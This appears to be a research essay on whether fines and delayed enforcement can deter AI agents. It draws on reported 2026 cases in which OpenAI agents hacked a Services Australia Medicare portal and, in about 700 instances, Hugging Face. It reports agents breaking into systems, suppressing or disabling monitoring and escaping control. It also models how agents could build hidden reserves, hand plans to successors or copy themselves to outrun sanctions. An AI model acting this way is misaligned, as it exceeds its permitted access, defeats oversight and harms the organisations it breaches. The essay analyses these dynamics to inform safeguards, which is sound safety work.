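On June 19, 2026, an AI agent inside OpenAI was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, it hacked into a Medicare statistics portal run by another, Services Australia, and retrieved public and non-public data. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reconstructs the response from emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by August 12, after a review covering billions of agent runs, but did not email Services Australia until September 10. Staff there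 checked the inbox once a day and found the message about 36 hours after it was sent. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email, and the government told the public on September 24 (Coker, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, 2026).

In July, OpenAI agents also attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, says about 700 agents were involved and the intrusion lasted roughly two and a half days (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). OpenAI announced the attack on July 21, and Bonta sued the company on November 16 (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

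| | Medicare portal | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Breach | June 19 | July, lasting about 2.5 days |
| OpenAI aware | By August 12 (day 54) | By July 21 |
| Victim told | September 10 (day 83) | By July 21 |
| Public told | September 24 (day 97) | July 21 |
| Official response | Taskforce and "rapid review" | Subpoena on September 30, lawsuit on November 16 |
| Penalty | None reported by December 1 | None yet; the lawsuit seeks $2,500 per violation from each defendant |

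In the Medicare case, 83 of the 97 days passed before OpenAI told the agency anything, so courts and regulators didn't cause most of the delay. The Hugging Face case moved faster at first, but the lawsuit still came about four months after the attack, and a judgment could take much longer.

Neither case tests whether a threat deters an agent, because there is no sign that the agents considered a penalty, and any penalty would fall on OpenAI. But the attack on Hugging Face suggests that a serious violation may need little foresight. Hugging Face concluded that the agents were after the answers to a cybersecurity test, which an agent could want even if it planned only a few days ahead. The gap between the attack and the lawsuit was more than 40 times as long as the attack itself, and a penalty that late would not have deterred such an agent.

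Both cases come from one company and became public, so they may not be typical. Bonta alleges that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27. He also accuses the company of obstructing the state's investigations, as CyberScoop reported in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026). OpenAI replies that it has published detailed technical and independent reports, and that every major AI lab has identified the same problem.

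If Bonta's figures are right and only disclosed incidents can lead to a penalty, the chance of a penalty is at most about a third. In the trading example, lowering the chance of a fine from a half to a third means the fine has to arrive within about six days, instead of fifteen, to leave any window.

### The same delay in more steps

An agent that takes one step every ten seconds takes 8,640 steps a day. A penalty that arrives after 90 days is about 778,000 steps away, and even the day and a half that OpenAI's email sat unread is almost 13,000 steps. For the penalty to keep half its weight over those 90 days, the agent would need a discount factor γ of about 0.9999991 per step. If its successor took a step every second, the same penalty would be 7.8 million steps away, even though the court still took 90 days to impose it.

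An agent's speed changes the weight it gives a delayed fine only if it discounts by the number of steps it takes before the fine arrives. If it discounts by calendar time, a fine due in 90 days has the same weight however fast the agent works. Nobody has established which of these describes language-model agents better, or whether either does.

For an agent that does discount by the step, how speed affects the window depends on what delays the long plan. Some plans have to wait for outside events, such as a client coming to trust the agent or an investment maturing. If the trading agent becomes ten times as fast, the ten-day fine moves from 10 steps away to 100, and a hundred-day wait becomes 1,000 steps. Both sides of the window inequality shrink by the same factor, so the window stays open but moves, and the agent now needs a γ between about 0.9931 and 0.9954. With its old γ of 0.945, it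 would value an expected fine of 20 at less than 0.1.

Other plans depend only on the agent's own work. A plan that takes 100 steps still takes 100 steps when the agent speeds up, but the agent now takes more steps before the fine arrives. In the trading example, the window closes once the agent is about 1.5 times as fast as before. If the fine arrives after two days instead of ten, the agent can become about 7.5 times as fast before the window closes. With a hard cut-off and a ten-day fine, it can become almost ten times as fast, provided the designer moves the cut-off to keep the fine inside it.

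Most real plans probably mix work and waiting. An agent might write the software for a hidden reserve in an hour, then need months to fill it without anyone noticing.

### Shorter plans for more capable agents

A more capable agent may also need fewer steps for the same plan, because it makes fewer mistakes and looks up less. METR notes in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions.

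Finishing sooner narrows the window much more than improving the odds of success does, just as the timing of a fine matters more than its size. Suppose the hidden reserve would be worth 10,000 and the trading agent has a 10% chance of building it, for an expected payoff of 1,000 as before. If the agent became certain to succeed, the window would barely stay open. But if the odds stayed the same and the agent finished in 66 days instead of 100, the window would close.

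The best-known measurements of capability are still METR's time horizons, which measure the length of tasks by how long a human expert would take. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) updated these measurements in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), crediting the news site The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months. If that continued, tasks of a hundred working days would be within reach in about 16 months.

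Individual measurements are noisy. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that the longest measured horizon rose from about five hours to about twelve with a model released two and a half months after the previous leader. The 95% confidence interval for the new figure ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A large systematic error in the estimates of human working time could put the horizons themselves off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is about four months of progress at the current rate, so it doesn't change the forecast much.

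A more serious doubt is whether METR's tasks resemble real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared estimates based on METR's measurements with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 equals about 18 months of progress at the current rate, and Naam finds that the gap is growing.

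METR's update also included tasks that need more judgment, such as designing new AI evaluations. METR's staff considered none of the evaluations the models designed useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Becoming hard to replace or hiding money from an employer for months seems to need this kind of judgment. Breaking into an exchange's records is much closer to the software and cybersecurity tasks in METR's main suite. Progress may therefore first shorten the plans that let an agent escape a sanction before it takes effect, and only later shorten the slower kinds of power-seeking.

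These task lengths don't measure how far ahead an agent cares, or how long it can run on its own. But greater ability can eliminate the workable range even if what the agent cares about stays the same. An agent with a hard cut-off of twelve days ignores a reserve that takes a hundred days to bring any benefit. If it finds a way to build the same reserve in eleven days, the benefit falls within its horizon.

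### Long plans from short-horizon agents

A firm could finish long projects with short-horizon agents by dividing the work into small pieces. Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, expect AI's main advantage to be in short, well-scoped decisions. They doubt that cognitive ability matters as much for long-term planning, noting that chief executives don't have the very highest IQs. That is weak evidence, because chief executives tend to be unusually smart and companies pay a great deal for their skills. But if Barak and Edelman are right about AI's advantage, people could do the long-term planning and leave the rest to short-horizon agents, which fast sanctions could deter.

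But the planner can also be a program. Suppose a coordinating program starts a new trading agent every morning, and each agent maximizes only its score for that day. The coordinator scores the agents by how much they add to the present value of the hidden reserve, discounted at 1% a day. On the first day, the reserve's eventual 1,000 is worth 366, so an agent that spends 10 to start it scores 356. Later agents score a little each day for looking after it. Together they carry out a hundred-day plan, although none of them optimizes for anything beyond its own day. MONA's overseer similarly gives a one-step agent credit for steps that will be useful later.

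A fine that arrives after ten days has no effect on any of these agents. The system plans far enough ahead to pursue the reserve, but its members don't plan far enough ahead to be deterred, which is the opposite of what the window is for. The coordinator could fix this by deducting expected fines from the daily scores, but it would need a reason to do so. If the coordinator is a firm, the threat of ordinary liability might be that reason. If it is an AI agent with a long horizon, the designer faces the original dilemma again with the coordinator.

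Testing the planning horizon of a whole multi-agent system, as well as that of each agent in it, is a sensible precaution. Blycha and colleagues define "AI agent" broadly enough to include several agents acting together, and they ask who is responsible when agents from different organizations pursue a shared goal by unlawful means. In such a case, nobody may have planned the result, so there might be no coordinator to punish.

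Agents working together can also finish a plan sooner. If all 700 agents in the attack on Hugging Face worked throughout, they put in 42,000 hours in two and a half days, equal to about 21 years of full-time human work. If ten days of the hundred-day plan have to happen in order and 700 agents can share the rest, the plan takes just over ten days. For a coordinator that discounts like the trading agent, a fine would then have to arrive within about a day and a half for there to be a workable range.

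METR's figures don't measure this kind of speed. METR counts a thousand one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many workers could easily share them. It uses "long task" to mean something like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems. A group of agents could therefore finish a large plan that divides easily, even if each agent had a short time horizon by METR's measure.

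### Memory and successors

An agent that keeps notes for its next session or its replacement can make plans that extend past the end of its own run. But the notes don't give it a reason to make such plans if it cares only about its own run.

The firm might supply the reason by accident. Suppose it replaces the trading agent every twelve trading days and, to encourage useful notes, adds a fraction λ of each successor's score to the predecessor's score. Because the successor's score includes the same fraction of the next agent's, an outcome k agents later counts for λ^k of its value. Suppose also that the exchange deducts fines from whichever agent is trading when they arrive.

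With λ at zero, an agent can break the rule near the end of its run and leave the fine to its successor. A λ above 0.5 prevents this, because the ten-day fine arrives during the same run or the next one, and its expected cost of 20, even when multiplied by λ, still exceeds the gain of 10. The hundred-day reserve pays off at least eight agents later, so an agent declines it if 1,000 × λ^8 is less than 10, which requires a λ below about 0.56. A firm that cared about continuity might well choose 0.8, and the reserve would then be worth 168 to the first agent, which would start it.

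Frequent model replacement also weakens slow penalties. Cotra notes that Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Claude Opus 4.5, and the Medicare breach took longer than that to become public. A penalty that arrives after a developer has replaced a model can deter that model only if the model gives some weight to what happens to its successor. Giving more weight to the successor also makes long plans more attractive to the model.

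Agents might eventually create successors without being told to. Blycha and colleagues cite research by Anthropic on whether AI models can copy themselves without access to a data center. A copy could continue the plan while the penalty stayed with the original, unless the law treated both as the same agent.

### Demand for longer horizons

Keeping an agent's horizon short costs money, because an agent in the workable range also turns down ordinary profitable projects. A competitor whose agent accepted a 20% return in thirty days would take almost all of that business.

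Customers mostly want agents to finish long tasks, and agents can do that without caring about the distant future. A person can approve each step of a year-long project, or a firm can divide it among short-horizon agents. But both take work, and a developer may get better results by rewarding an agent for how a project turns out after several weeks. If one developer did this successfully, others would find it hard to keep judging each step before seeing its results, especially once their agents' work became too complicated for anyone to judge that way.

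Training methods may slow the growth of agents' planning horizons for a while. Much recent progress in coding and mathematics comes from reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Newsroom America, summarizing *MIT Technology Review*, notes that the method is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. Developers therefore have a practical reason to train on quick rewards, whatever they think about safety. But the work they cannot yet train for is valuable, so they also have a strong commercial reason to overcome the difficulty.

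Attempts to make agents safer could have the same effect. Training an agent on penalties for violations discovered much later may teach it to care about whether anyone will ever find out.

A firm that allows only short-horizon agents might not be able to make its own staff comply. Blycha and colleagues believe agents are already operating inside most organizations without approval, often without the directors' knowledge. An exchange would have even less control over its customers' agents, which is a reason to rely more on fast sanctions than on limiting horizons.

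### Ways to keep the window open

Enforcement can also become faster, but the gain depends on which part speeds up. In the Medicare case, if OpenAI had detected the breach immediately and nothing else had changed, the public would have learned of it after 43 days instead of 97. If OpenAI had also told Services Australia at once, the delay would have been 14 days, or about 121,000 steps at one step every ten seconds. That is still very long for a fast agent, so the first sanction probably has to come from software. Blycha and colleagues mention an Nvidia system that confines each agent to an isolated environment and can quarantine, from separate hardware, any agent that tries to leave. This quarantine could take effect within a few steps.

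It also works only for violations that software can recognize, and recognizing them may become harder. Boone reports that Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's own disclosures that agents inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts and disabled monitoring, and that research had found models to be harder to supervise as they become more capable. People may also come to rely on AI systems to monitor other AI systems without being sure that the monitors would report what they saw. Detection could therefore become slower or less certain while reporting, proof and execution become faster.

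A designer could also retest the agent regularly and adjust its horizon or the sanction. The less slack the window has, the more often the designer would need to retest. Suppose, pessimistically, that the time an agent needs for a long plan halves every 3.6 months, in line with METR's doubling rate. The trading agent's window would then close in about two months with a ten-day fine, but in more than ten months with a two-day fine. Fast sanctions therefore make the window wider at the start and give the designer more time between tests.

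Two months should be enough to run the tests, since METR needs one to two weeks to measure a new model. The results might not be accurate enough, however. Kinniment and colleagues warn in the full title of their update that the capabilities they study "are getting harder to measure". Tests of how far ahead an agent cares would probably be even less reliable, because models' answers to questions about time depend on the wording.

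Another option is to set deadlines for sanctions in agent steps. If a sanction must follow within 1,000 steps, the exchange has about 2.8 hours to sanction an agent that takes a step every ten seconds, and about 17 minutes if the agent becomes ten times as fast. An exchange that could not act that quickly would have to slow the agent down. If the agent could take only one step every ten minutes, a fine that takes ten days to arrive would be 390 steps away instead of 23,400.

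The exchange could also suspend the agent as soon as it suspected a violation. If the agent took no steps until the tribunal ruled, the fine would arrive on its next step, even if the ruling took a year. This helps only if the agent discounts by the step and has nothing to do elsewhere during the suspension. An agent that kept trading on another exchange would keep taking steps, so the fine would be as remote as before.

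Any rule that measures time in steps also needs a definition of a step that the agent can't exploit. A language-model agent can write a program that places a thousand orders and run it in a single step, which the exchange would count as hardly any time.
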